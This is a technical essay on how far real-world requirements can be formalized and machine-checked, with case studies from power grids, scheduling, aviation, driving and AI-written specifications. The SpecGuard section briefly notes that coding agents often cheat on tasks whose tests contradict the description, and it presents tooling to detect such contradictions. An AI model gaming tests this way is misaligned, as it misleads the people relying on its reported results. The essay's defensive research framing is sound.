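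They also inserted one fault into each of the 64 requirements, for instance by reversing the rule that the machine must disconnect when the dialysis fluid is too cold. None of the faults made the requirements contradict one another. Comparing each faulty requirement with the original revealed 63 of the 64 faults, but a real project with a wrong requirement has no correct original to compare it with.

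### Regulations

Law is harder to formalize because legislators don't write with software in mind. Researchers have tried to turn it into logic since at least 1986, when Sergot and colleagues encoded parts of the British Nationality Act as a computer program. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (López and Hildebrandt, 2024) reviews work on checking whether an organisation's procedures obey the rules that govern them. The review covers literature up to September 2017 and includes 46 studies from 5,018 search results.

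Only 21 of the 46 studies translated an actual regulation. The others were theoretical or referred to laws only in general terms. In 41 of the studies, people had to translate by hand. The first step was usually to select paragraphs that looked like good candidates, and a later step was to identify requirements that no program could check.

So the review can't show how much legal text can be formalized, and López and Hildebrandt call the evidence on the depth and breadth of formalization inconclusive. The studies often formalized a single section of a law or standard, such as section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on financial reporting, which is weak evidence about whether the other sections can be formalized. It is also unclear what to count. One study of an online shop derived 118 controls from 52 compliance requirements, and a success rate would depend on whether the controls or the requirements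 were counted.

Researchers also disagreed about which logic to use. The most popular one describes what happens over time but has no built-in concepts of permission or obligation, and critics argue that people using it therefore write formulas that look natural but misstate the law. All this work predates large language models, which may have made translating laws into logic much easier, though using them can't resolve a statute's ambiguity.

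### Specifications written by machines

Several recent experiments test whether AI can write the specification itself. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) is the most informative about which tasks can be formalized. Biyani and Dvijotham took 349 real programming tasks, each with a problem description and tests that the finished code must pass, and altered a test in each to contradict the description. Coding agents often cheat on such tasks, so detecting the contradiction first would be useful.

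One AI agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification in Lean. Another translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two, and Lean checks a proof that no program f can satisfy both:

¬∃f (Spec(f) ∧ Test(f))

In one task, for example, software should print every year with four digits, so the year 1 appears as 0001. The altered test requires 001, and the proof takes one short calculation.

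With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system proved the contradiction in 51.1% of attempts. In another 6%, it detected the contradiction by running the specification, without a proof. It gave no verdict in 34.9% and wrongly found no contradiction in 8.1%. Biyani and Dvijotham also labelled each task by what a specification would have to represent, without looking at the system's verdicts. The rates differ greatly between labels.

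| What the specification must represent | Tasks | Proved | No verdict | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sequence of changes to stored information | 18 | 68.5% | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| Only the explicit inputs | 81 | 63.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| The behaviour of surrounding software | 202 | 51.0% | 35.3% | 8.6% |
| Something outside the available software | 5 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| Particular data stored with the project | 28 | 25.0% | 41.7% | 27.4% |
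| A demanding algorithm | 15 | 17.8% | 68.9% | 2.2% |

The system gave no answer on most tasks with demanding algorithms, but it seldom answered incorrectly. Its results on tasks that depend on stored data are more worrying, because it was wrong on more than a quarter of those tasks. A gatekeeper can handle a missing verdict by rejecting the output or asking a person, but it has no reason to do either when a verdict is confident but wrong. Some groups of tasks are tiny, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

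In 51 of the 349 tasks, the description did not specify the behavior that the altered test checked. For example, one description explained how to stack matrices, while the altered test concerned multiplying them. The system should give no verdict in such cases, and it gave none in 57% of attempts. It produced proofs in 32%, which is odd if the description really didn't specify the behavior. The agent may have inferred it from the existing code or from general knowledge. Those verdicts count as correct because every altered test was wrong, but in ordinary use it is risky for a specification to go beyond what the user said.

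An annotator examined 60 of the proofs, all of which Lean had accepted, and judged 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious. One spurious proof never used the test's requirement, so it would have succeeded with any requirement. The researchers also investigated 99 wrong verdicts and traced 69% to the step connecting the specification to the tests, and none to Lean's checking.

These rates also partly measure the system rather than the tasks. When the system could see the original tests alongside the altered ones, the share of proofs rose from 51.1% to 67.0%. On 187 small, self-contained problems from another collection, 180 of the system's specifications were provably equivalent to human-written ones. Of 22 real contradictions that the researchers found in public software projects, the system proved eight, detected one more without a proof, missed one and gave no verdict on twelve.

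*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) deals with a smaller unit, the single sentence about what a piece of code should do. Its system, Monty, generates several formal versions of a sentence and tests each against the code. It also translates each version back into English to check whether any clause was dropped or added. If two good candidates remain, it finds a case where they differ and has the user choose the right one.

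The evaluation of Monty covered 541 sentences about 22 Java classes. On the main set of 416, a fairly small model got 312 right (75%) on its own and 315 right with Monty, which was 91.6% of the sentences Monty answered. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from declining to answer. This is still useful for safety, because a missing specification is easier to notice than a wrong one.

The results were much worse on 66 sentences that made deliberately wrong or misleading claims about the code. The small model translated 11 correctly on its own and only 5 with Monty. A larger model translated 36 correctly on its own and 38 with Monty. Liu and colleagues think models are biased towards assertions that look valid. This is a serious weakness, because a specification is meant to describe what the code should do even when the code does something else.

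### What the samples leave out

All these studies except the occupational index counted material that had already been filtered. Mavridou and colleagues kept only what their logic could express. Hall and Eiers used medical devices, where engineers already write requirements as numbered sentences with limits and units. The legal researchers chose which paragraphs to use. Every task in SpecGuard came with tests, so someone had already found a way to check at least part of the answer. In Monty's main set, a language model wrote the English sentences from existing formal specifications, so each sentence already had a formal counterpart.

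The effect on an overall estimate can be large. Suppose that 90% of the written requirements for some job are formalizable, and that they cover half of what people want from it. If none of the unwritten half is formalizable, then 45% of the whole is. If all of it is, the total is 95%. The sample can't narrow this range, because it contains nothing from the unwritten half. The lower end seems more likely, since people tend not to write down what they find hard to state, but they also leave some things out only because they are obvious.

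The occupational index avoids this filter by covering chief executives as well as payroll clerks. But it records each task as a single entry, whether the task is filing a form or deciding to close a factory. Weighting tasks by their importance to the job barely changes the scores, and a task's importance to the job is not the same as the harm a mistake could do.

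## Certified schedules, routes and power dispatch

Scheduling, routing and power dispatch show how well formal specifications work once people depend on them, which counts of tasks can't. People in these fields have been writing their problems as mathematics and solving them by computer for decades. Grid operators, for example, use such methods every day to choose which power plants will run the next day.

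A plan can have two kinds of certificate. A feasibility certificate shows that the plan breaks no constraint, such as the capacity of a truck or power line. An optimality certificate shows that no other feasible plan is cheaper. The plan itself usually serves as the feasibility certificate, since a checker can test it against each constraint. Optimality is harder to certify because it is a claim about every other possible plan, including those nobody has examined.

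### Two power plants

Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity for an hour. Plant A can supply up to 60 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and plant B can supply up to 80 MW at $50. If a and b are the outputs of the two plants, the problem is to

minimise 20a + 50b, where a + b = 100, 0 ≤ a ≤ 60 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 80.

This is a linear program, meaning that the cost and the constraints involve only sums of fixed multiples of the unknowns. The natural plan is to run A at its full 60 MW and get the other 40 MW from B, which costs 20 × 60 + 50 × 40 = $3,200. This plan is feasible because the outputs add up to 100 MW and neither plant exceeds its limit.

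The proof that no plan is cheaper needs only two more numbers, called dual prices: 50 for demand and 30 for A's capacity. They come from rewriting the cost of any plan as

20a + 50b = 50(a + b) − 30a.

The outputs must add up to 100, so the first term is always 5,000. Plant A can produce at most 60, so the second term subtracts at most 1,800. Every feasible plan therefore costs at least $3,200. Anyone can check this without knowing how the solver, the program that searches for the best plan, found 50 and 30.

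The prices also measure how much one more megawatt of demand or capacity would change the total cost. One more megawatt of demand would add $50, because it would have to come from B. One more megawatt of capacity at A would save $30 by replacing a megawatt from B. More capacity at B would save nothing because B already has spare capacity, so its price is zero.

In general, let y be the price on demand, and let u and v be the prices on the capacity of A and B, neither of them negative. If y − u ≤ 20 and y − v ≤ 50, then every feasible plan costs at least

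100y − 60u − 80v.

Any prices that obey these two rules give a valid bound, but badly chosen ones give a weaker bound. For example, prices of 40 on demand and 20 on A's capacity prove only that every plan costs at least $2,800. A theorem called strong duality guarantees that if a linear program has a best plan, some set of prices gives a bound equal to that plan's cost. A gatekeeper could therefore check an AI's plan and prices with a few lines of arithmetic.

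### Plants that are on or off

Most power plants can't run at just any level. Suppose B has to produce at least 50 MW whenever it is on. The $3,200 plan is now infeasible, because it has B running at 40 MW. To express the new rule, let x be 1 if B is on and 0 if it is off, and require

50x ≤ b ≤ 80x.

Dual prices alone no longer give the right answer, because a linear program can't require x to be a whole number. It allows x = 0.6, which lets B produce anything from 30 to 48 MW, so the old plan qualifies again. That plan's cost of $3,200 is still a valid lower bound, but the plan can't be carried out because B must be either on or off.

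Solvers deal with this by branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and finds a bound for each. If B is off, A would have to supply 100 MW, which is impossible. If B is on, the cost of any plan is

20a + 50b = 20(a + b) + 30b ≥ 2,000 + 1,500 = 3,500.

Running both plants at 50 MW costs exactly $3,500, so this is the best plan. With n plants there could be up to 2ⁿ cases, but a solver can discard a whole group once the group's bound is no better than the cost of a plan it already has.

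If the solver has to stop early, the cost of its best plan may still be above the lower bound. The optimality gap is the difference between the two as a share of the plan's cost. It limits how much money a better plan could save, but there may be no better plan. For example, before the split into cases, a solver that had already found the optimal $3,500 plan would report a gap of 300/3,500, or about 8.6%.

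### Proof logs

A serious problem can have millions of cases, and the solver may have bugs. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) says that proving an entire solver correct is unrealistic because there is so much code. It recommends instead that the solver produce a certificate with each answer.

VIPR is a standard format for such certificates. The file starts with the constraints of the problem and then lists new constraints, each with the reason it follows from earlier ones. VIPR allows only three kinds of reasoning. The solver can add up multiples of earlier constraints, as in the proof with dual prices. It can argue by cases, such as B being on or off. It can also round down, so if x and y are whole numbers and x + y ≤ 3.7, then x + y ≤ 3. According to *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023), the certificate in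 effect replays the solver's search. VeriPB, a proof checker, does a similar job for problems in which every unknown is 0 or 1.

*Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) describes how the solver SCIP writes these logs. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) tested the logs' format on 107 problems and found their sizes "often surprisingly manageable", although the solver ran out of memory on some problems.

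Fidelity is still a concern. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) warns that a programming mistake can make the problem at the top of the file differ from the one people meant to solve. It adds that most solvers at the time gave no output that could be used to check their results. So when a company says its schedule is within 1% of the optimum, that figure may well come from the solver alone, with no confirmation from an independent checker.

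### A tour of 81,998 bars

The largest proof of this kind for a journey on real roads is in the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. It solves a travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. The tour takes 15,386,177 seconds, or just over 178 days, and the proof shows that no other order of stops would be even one second shorter. Checking every tour was impossible because the number of tours has more than 367,000 digits.

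The proof uses linear programming and branch and bound, as in the example with two plants. The program gives every link between two bars a number from 0 to 1. In a real tour, the number would be 1 for each link the walker uses and 0 for the rest. The program then adds rules that all tours obey, such as that the numbers on the links at each bar must add up to two, because the walker arrives once and leaves once. Each new rule can raise the lower bound, and when the rules stop helping, the program splits the problem into cases.

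Finding the tour was much easier than proving it optimal. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun, an expert on such searches, received the data on 10 December 2024 and within an hour had a tour less than four hours (about 0.09%) longer than the optimum. That tour would have been good enough for anyone who just wanted to visit the bars. He found a tour of the optimal length the next day. The whole project took three months and the equivalent of about 44 years on a single processor core, and the search went through 2,121 subproblems.

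The proof also holds only for a table of 3.4 billion estimated walking times from route-planning software, so a flooded footpath could make another tour quicker. The original list had 90,680 bars, but some shared coordinates, possibly because they were on different floors of one building. The University of Waterloo explains that the team had no easy way to time stairs and lifts, so it kept only one bar at each location.

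### Running a power grid

Grid operators must solve a scheduling problem called unit commitment every day, so they can't spend three months on it. *On MIP Formulations for the Unit Commitment* (Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson, 2018) defines the problem as deciding which power plants to turn on and how much each should produce to meet forecast demand at the lowest cost. The schedule must also satisfy the physics of the network and limits on how fast plants can change their output.

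Operators therefore stop the solver once the gap is small enough. Energy Exemplar's *Performance MIP Relative Gap*, from the manual for a power-market simulator, recommends a gap of 0.1% to 1% for unit commitment. This is a vendor's advice, and grid operators may choose other values. Energy Exemplar explains that a gap of 0.5% means the best possible plan is at most half a percent better than the current one. If a day's electricity cost $10 million to produce, the best plan would save at most $50,000. But another plan within the gap might switch on different plants, so the choice can matter a great deal to a plant's owner even when it hardly affects the total cost.

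A feasible plan could still leave some people without power. Knueven and colleagues include variables for a mismatch between supply and demand and for a shortage of reserves, so a plan with a shortfall could satisfy every equation. Planners normally discourage shortfalls by adding a large penalty to the cost, and they set its size by judging how bad a power cut is.

The physics of the grid is a bigger difficulty. The two-plant example ignored the network, and schedules often use linear approximations of it. In a real alternating-current grid, the equations connecting voltages to power flows are nonlinear. Keskin (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of SDP, SOCP, and QC Convex Relaxations*, explains that this makes it impractical to find the exact cheapest way to run a large network. Researchers instead use convex relaxations, which replace the set of real operating points with a larger set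 that has a simpler shape, in which a solver can reliably find the cheapest point. Since the larger set contains all the real operating points, none of them can cost less than the cheapest point in the larger set.

*Strengthening AC optimal power flow relaxation through offline bound tightening* (An, Crozier and Dey, 2026) tested such bounds on PGLib, a public collection of test networks. Recalculating everything for each new case gave an average gap of 3.80%. Doing most of the work once for each network and reusing it as demand changed gave an average gap of 4.32% and was about 272 times faster. Both gaps are well above the 0.1% to 1% suggested for unit commitment, so the proof about cost is currently weaker for the more faithful model of the grid.

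A relaxation doesn't certify feasibility, because its cheapest point may not be a real operating point. In *Enhancing Power Systems Transmission Adequacy via Optimal BESS Siting and Sizing* (2026), a study of where to install batteries, the solution satisfied the exact versions of the relaxed equations to within about a millionth of the study's base unit, but the resulting voltages still did not satisfy the full power-flow equations. Changing the penalty for losses helped only a little, and power at the worst point was still out of balance by about a tenth of a unit. Such a plan needs to be checked before use by putting its voltages into the exact equations, which is easy to do.

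### The Iberian blackout

Grid operators also check that the grid would stay within its limits if something failed unexpectedly. The usual rule, N-1, requires this for any single failure, such as the loss of a power plant or a line. A computer can test each failure on a list.

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. European rules required an official investigation, and a panel of 49 experts from regulators and grid operators published its final report in March 2026. The panel blamed a combination of factors that made the voltage rise quickly and power plants disconnect one after another, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

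Reactive power, a component of alternating current that delivers no net energy but affects voltage, was central to the event. A plant that absorbs reactive power lowers the nearby voltage. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), Spanish renewable plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to the power they produced, whatever the voltage was. So when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Alalem Albustami and Taha (2025) estimate in *The Iberian Blackout* that a drop of about 500 MW in the minute before the collapse removed about 100 megavars of absorption.

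At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage. It had been absorbing another 165 megavars, so its loss pushed the voltage up further. More plants disconnected about 19 seconds later, each making it harder for the others to stay connected, and by 12:33:24 the grid had collapsed. Automatic defences cut off some customers as intended, but Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the defences were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, which makes the grid's frequency fall, and not for runaway voltage.

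The voltage on the main grid was within its limits when the first transformer disconnected. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual report, puts it at 417.9 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt side, where Spain allowed up to 435. The voltage that mattered was on the other side of the transformer, where it was too high. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) suggests a likely reason. Transformers can adjust the ratio between the two sides, but they typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before doing so, and the voltage was rising faster than that. (Two power companies with plants in Spain, Iberdrola and Endesa, sponsored this review.)

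One of the plants meant to help control voltage in the south had become unavailable the evening before. According to the ESIG presentation, the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, carried out security assessments that morning and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. Red Eléctrica (2026) stresses that, according to the panel's report, all its analyses met the security criteria in the regulations.

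The criteria could be met because, as Alalem Albustami and Taha explain, standard checks of possible failures look at the steady voltages and flows that the main grid would settle into. They don't cover how fast the voltage rises on the way, or whether it trips the protective relays inside power plants before anything can bring it down. Staff had to manually connect Spain's shunt reactors, large devices that absorb reactive power, and about 42% of this capacity was not in use at 12:32. The final report, as Alalem Albustami and Taha cite it, found manual control too slow for the last 38 seconds. Enlit, an energy trade publication, reports that the panel wants operational planning to account for rapid changes in voltage and to keep enough fast-acting reactive power in reserve. This is good evidence that earlier planning did not do so adequately, though the recommendation doesn't show exactly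 what the Spanish operator's software calculated.

Even the official scale for classifying incidents did not count the voltage rise as a violation. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) includes an extract from the final report, which notes that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. This rule is for reporting incidents and had no part in planning, but the people who wrote it evidently did not expect high voltage to do so much damage so quickly.

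The operator, Red Eléctrica, gives a different explanation in *The SO presents its report* (2025). It says its daily calculations assumed that all generators would follow the voltage-control rules, and that some did not. The panel also found that some conventional plants fell short of the requirements and that many plants had protection settings that did not match them. In terms of Jackson's formula, an assumed fact about the environment was false. But an official Spanish inquiry blamed both "bad planning" by the operator and errors at conventional plants, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*.

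Red Eléctrica also argues that the rules require the grid to survive one failure, and that this event involved at least nine. This argument is less convincing because the disconnections were a cascade, and earlier ones caused at least some of the later ones. A check that included the plants' relays might have counted those as results of a single failure.

Alalem Albustami and Taha have since written such a check. They built a model of a 2,000-node grid that reproduces the blackout's mechanism and considered 74 possible events, such as the loss of one plant. Detailed simulations showed that 33 of them would make other plants disconnect. The check flagged all 33, along with 11 harmless events. It certified 25 events as safe, and no plant it had cleared disconnected in the simulations.

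*The Race between Protection and Control* (Alalem Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) calculates how much fast-acting reactive power a grid needs to hold in reserve. A relay starts a timer when the voltage gets too high and disconnects the plant only if the timer runs out. The specification therefore requires the voltage to fall far enough to reset each timer that starts before it runs out. This turns the problem into a linear program. In simulations of 108 dangerous events on four model grids, plants disconnected 1,363 times when there was no response. With the calculated response, none disconnected in the first two seconds. This result is for relays that reset as soon as the voltage falls below the level that triggered them. Some relays need a further drop of 2%, which can change the necessary reserve considerably.

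So the missing requirement could be formalized, and engineers could have checked it if they had thought to write it down and had the right data. That data would be hard to get, because a grid operator would need measurements from inside plants that other companies own. In tests on four other model grids, Alalem Albustami and Taha found that measurements from the main grid alone were not enough to reach a safety verdict for 98% of plants.

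### Boston's school timetable

In Boston, the trouble was with the objective. The school district wanted teenagers to start school later because research had linked early starts to poor sleep and learning. But the same buses serve several schools in turn, so a later start for one school can mean an earlier start for another. Researchers at MIT developed an algorithm to choose start times and bus routes together. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas et al., 2019) reports that in December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved the first reform of start times in 30 years.

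The plan would have changed the start times of 84% of the city's 125 public schools, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). Parents protested, and the city never put the new times into effect (Slashdot's *MIT's Elegant Schoolbus Algorithm Was No Match For Angry Parents* reproduces part of the Boston Globe's account). They objected to what the plan would do to their families' days, and a proof that the algorithm had worked correctly would not have addressed that objection.

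The district had considered parents' wishes. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* says the criteria came from community feedback and the algorithm looked for timetables on their efficiency frontier, where improving a timetable on one criterion means making it worse on another. Many timetables can be on the frontier, so someone has to choose between them.

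Suppose one timetable gives 9,000 teenagers a later start and 6,000 younger children an unwelcome early one, while a second gives 5,000 teenagers a later start and 1,000 younger children an early one. Both could be on the frontier. If every child counts equally, the second is better, by 4,000 to 3,000. If a teenager's sleep counts double, the first is better, by 12,000 to 9,000. A solver can find the best timetable for either weighting, but it can't determine how much a teenager's sleep is worth compared with a seven-year-old's.

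The district's survey found that Boston's parents did not agree on this either, with opposing preferences within every school. The existing start times also raised a question of fairness, because schools in whiter and better-off areas were more likely to have the most popular ones, according to an article reposted by The Living Library. Making the distribution fairer would have meant taking popular times away from some families who had them.

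Bertsimas et al. used local search, which improves a timetable step by step, so the plan had no optimality certificate, or proof that it was the best possible. A certificate would have made no difference to the protests. A limit on how far any school's start time could move might have helped and would have been easy to add to the specification, but it would also have given fewer teenagers a later start.

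The same team's work on bus routes was better received. MIT estimated that the city could eliminate about 50 routes and save $3 million to $5 million a year, and Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) credits the algorithm with savings at the top of that range. The routing problem treated school start times as fixed, so the city could use the new routes without first deciding which students should start earlier.

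## Control of vehicles, aircraft and machines

A controller is software that repeatedly reads sensors and decides what a machine should do next, such as how hard a car should brake. To specify one, engineers need the states it must avoid, the states it must reach and a model of the physics. For a car's brakes, a state could be the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. The states to avoid are collisions. The specification also needs states to reach, because otherwise a controller that never let the car move would satisfy it. The model describes how speed and distance change when the brakes are on.

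Speed and distance vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states and no amount of testing can cover them all. A proof can.

### Barrier certificates and a wet road

A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state a number and proves that the machine never enters an unsafe state. It must meet three conditions:

- B is zero or negative in every state where the machine may start.
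- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- B never increases while the machine moves as the model describes.

B therefore starts at or below zero and cannot rise. Since B is positive in every unsafe state, the machine never reaches one.

Suppose a car is travelling at v metres per second, d metres from a stationary obstacle, and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs v²/12 metres to stop, which is 75 metres at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A suitable certificate is the distance it needs minus the distance it has:

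B = v²/12 − d

The first condition holds if the car starts braking with enough room. The second holds because a car that has gone past the obstacle's position has a negative d, which makes B positive. For the third, if the car actually brakes at b m/s², B changes at the rate

v × (1 − b/6).

This is zero when b is 6 and negative when the brakes do better, so the car always stops in time.

On a wet road the car may brake at only 3 m/s². B then rises at a rate of v/2, the third condition fails, and the car needs 150 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 100 metres away, the car hits it at about 17 m/s (62 km/h). The proof is still valid for a car that brakes at 6 m/s², but it gives no guarantee on this road. Replacing 6 with 3 would give a proof that works on both roads, but the car would have to keep twice the distance on dry ones.

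A program can check a certificate by confirming three inequalities, without working out the machine's path from each starting point. Finding a certificate means choosing one function from infinitely many. Physics suggests the right one for a braking car, but there may be no obvious candidate when a neural network is steering. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, Ammann proposes that AI search for certificates and a small trusted program check them. Some of these certificates would themselves be neural networks. Checking can still be laborious when there are many variables, because the inequalities must hold in every state.

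### Collision avoidance in the air

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to warn pilots who are about to collide with another aircraft. It gives only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It chooses the advice from a huge table of scores, which its designers calculated by penalising near collisions heavily and interruptions slightly. They penalised interruptions because pilots would not accept a system that interrupted them constantly, so ACAS X doesn't always give the most cautious advice.

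In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) studied when collision-avoidance advice is safe. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The table of advice was too big to verify directly, so for each piece of advice they worked out a set of positions and speeds from which following it would always prevent a near collision. They proved these results in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion.

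The proofs assume that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, and that the pilot responds within a set time and with at least a minimum acceleration. Pilots do not always respond this way. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after an older warning system and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

Jeannin and colleagues then compared their results with version 13 of the table, which covers 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advice. They began with the 196 billion in which no advice was yet in force. In about 15 billion of these, the table's advice did not meet the proved conditions, although other advice would have. Many of these cases were harmless, because ACAS X could strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. When they allowed for such a correction, between 32 million and 899 million failures remained,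 depending on how quickly and how sharply they assumed pilots would react.

In one of the unsafe cases, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards another that is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500. If neither changes course, they will pass in 20 seconds with the first about 560 feet above the second. But ACAS X advises the first aircraft's pilot not to climb. If the pilot levels off at once and no further advice follows, the other aircraft descends into the near-collision zone. The ACAS X team had independently found this problem in simulations and was fixing it.

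In another case, ACAS X advises an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute to maintain its descent, while a second aircraft 300 feet above is descending at 3,000 feet per minute. Even the strongest later advice to descend, at 2,500 feet per minute, would be too weak, and by then it would also be too late to climb. Advice to climb or stop descending would have worked if ACAS X had given it at the start.

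Not every failure is a real danger, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. The comparison also tested the table rather than proving anything about it. It covered only the listed states, while ACAS X interpolates between them, and it assumed that the positions of both aircraft were known exactly.

In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) dropped the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. They proved that under certain conditions the pilot can always avoid a collision, even if the other aircraft makes the worst possible moves. They still had to limit how sharply the other aircraft could manoeuvre, since no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile one.

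### Trains and traffic rules

Railways are an easier setting because a train can move only along its track and one operator controls all the trains. Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 with driverless trains, and engineers developed its safety-critical software with the B method. Engineers using this method first describe the system mathematically, including properties that must always hold, such as that two trains never occupy the same section of track. They then add detail in stages until they have a program, and prove at each stage that the new version is faithful to the previous one. The line also has platform doors that keep people off the track, so its builders partly shaped the physical environment to fit the model.

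Roads have no such doors, and the rules for using them are in ordinary language. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated rules for German motorways into logic and replaced vague words with numbers. For example, they counted traffic as congested if at least three vehicles ahead in the lane were doing no more than 10 km/h. Their safe following distance is

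v²/(2b) − u²/(2c) + vt

where v and b are the car's own speed and braking, u and c are those of the vehicle in front, and t is the reaction time. They set b to 10 m/s², c to 10.5 and t to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles are doing 30 m/s, the required gap is only about 11 metres. If the car behind can brake at only 6 m/s², it needs about 41 metres. The rule is precise in both cases, but whether it keeps anyone safe depends on the numbers.

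They also checked the rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 63% kept the safe distance, 78% obeyed the speed limit and only 37% obeyed every rule tested. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) argue in *No More Traffic Tickets* that an automated vehicle's compliance can be fully controlled unless other road users break the rules, which these recordings suggest is common.

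A more recent attempt used a language model, GPT-4.1, to do the translating. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, gave it 20 rules that German courts had derived about solid white lines. Their method asks the model to describe the scene before writing any logic, and it got 15 rules right. Two simpler methods got 11 and 12. Three rules defeated all the methods:

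- If a lane is too narrow for overtaking without crossing the line, the driver must not begin to overtake.
- Crossing the line does not in itself violate the separate ban on overtaking.
- A pedestrian crossing the road may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane.

These are harder to formalize than "do not cross the line" because they concern what is possible, how one law relates to another, and what someone is entitled to assume. They don't look impossible, though, and a newer model might be able to do it.

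Vague terms are a more lasting problem. When a rule called for a safe distance, the model often wrote a condition named "safe distance" without specifying the distance in metres. Zin and colleagues note that people who draft laws use such terms deliberately, to leave room for interpretation.

Britain has the same difficulty with its standard for self-driving vehicles, which must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation, reports that an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of the phrase, so the government proposes to describe it through behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. Examiners can judge these behaviours, as they do in driving tests, but a checker would need more exact definitions.

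Traffic rules can also conflict, as when a driver has to cross a solid line to avoid a pedestrian. *Formal methods to comply with rules* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) describes ranking the rules, with clearance from pedestrians above staying in lane. It also includes informal rules and cultural expectations among the rules of the road, but these have no official text to formalize.

Checking even an exact driving rule requires predicting what other drivers will do. In *MakSafe*, Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026) built a checker for the rule that a car must always be more than two seconds from a collision. In their example, a car doing 5 m/s must choose between two lanes. The checker rejects the right lane because the vehicle there is doing 2 m/s and the car would reach it in about 1.8 seconds. It accepts the left lane because the vehicle there is also doing 5 m/s. But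 the checker assumes that other vehicles keep their present acceleration. If the vehicle on the left braked at 6 m/s², the car would hit it in about 1.5 seconds unless the car braked too.

### "On the ground" in Warsaw

The 1993 accident in Warsaw depended on how the aircraft detected that it was on the ground, a condition that sounds much simpler than careful driving. According to the accident report, which the University of Bielefeld reproduces, the Airbus A320 unlocked reverse thrust and the ground spoilers (wing panels that help it slow down) only when the shock absorbers in its landing gear were compressed. Easterbrook's account, in which the software relied on wheel pulses, simplifies this.

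The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway. The software did not unlock the two systems until the left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The pilot had tried the wheel brakes after the first contact, but they did not work either, because they needed the wheels to be turning as fast as they would at 72 knots, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*.

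The software did what its specification required. People wanted reverse thrust to be impossible in the air and available on the ground, but the specification prevented it in the air in a way that also delayed it on the ground. Requiring landing gear compression on only one side would have unlocked reverse thrust nine seconds sooner, but a single faulty sensor might then have unlocked it in flight. The aircraft was also flying about 20 knots faster than recommended.

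In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin later formalized the crew manual's description of the brakes and found that doing so helped to expose ambiguities and gaps. This is a good reason to write such conditions formally.

### Recognising a pedestrian

Shock absorbers give a simple reading, but a self-driving car also has to decide whether something in a camera image is a pedestrian, which is probably the hardest part of the system to specify. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels is a list of 1.8 million numbers. Nobody knows how to write down which of these lists show a pedestrian, who may be pushing a bicycle, wearing a costume or standing half hidden behind a van. Any program for this task would lack a specification, whether or not it used a neural network. In practice, engineers use images that people have labelled, which specify the right answer only for those images.

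One way round this is to specify the behaviour of the whole car and derive what its vision must achieve. If a car doing 30 m/s can brake at 6 m/s² and takes half a second to react, it has to detect any obstacle from at least 90 metres away. Engineers can test that without defining a pedestrian, but they still have to define an obstacle, and the definition has to exclude harmless objects because a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag is also dangerous. The car may also need to recognise a pedestrian to predict that they could step into the road.

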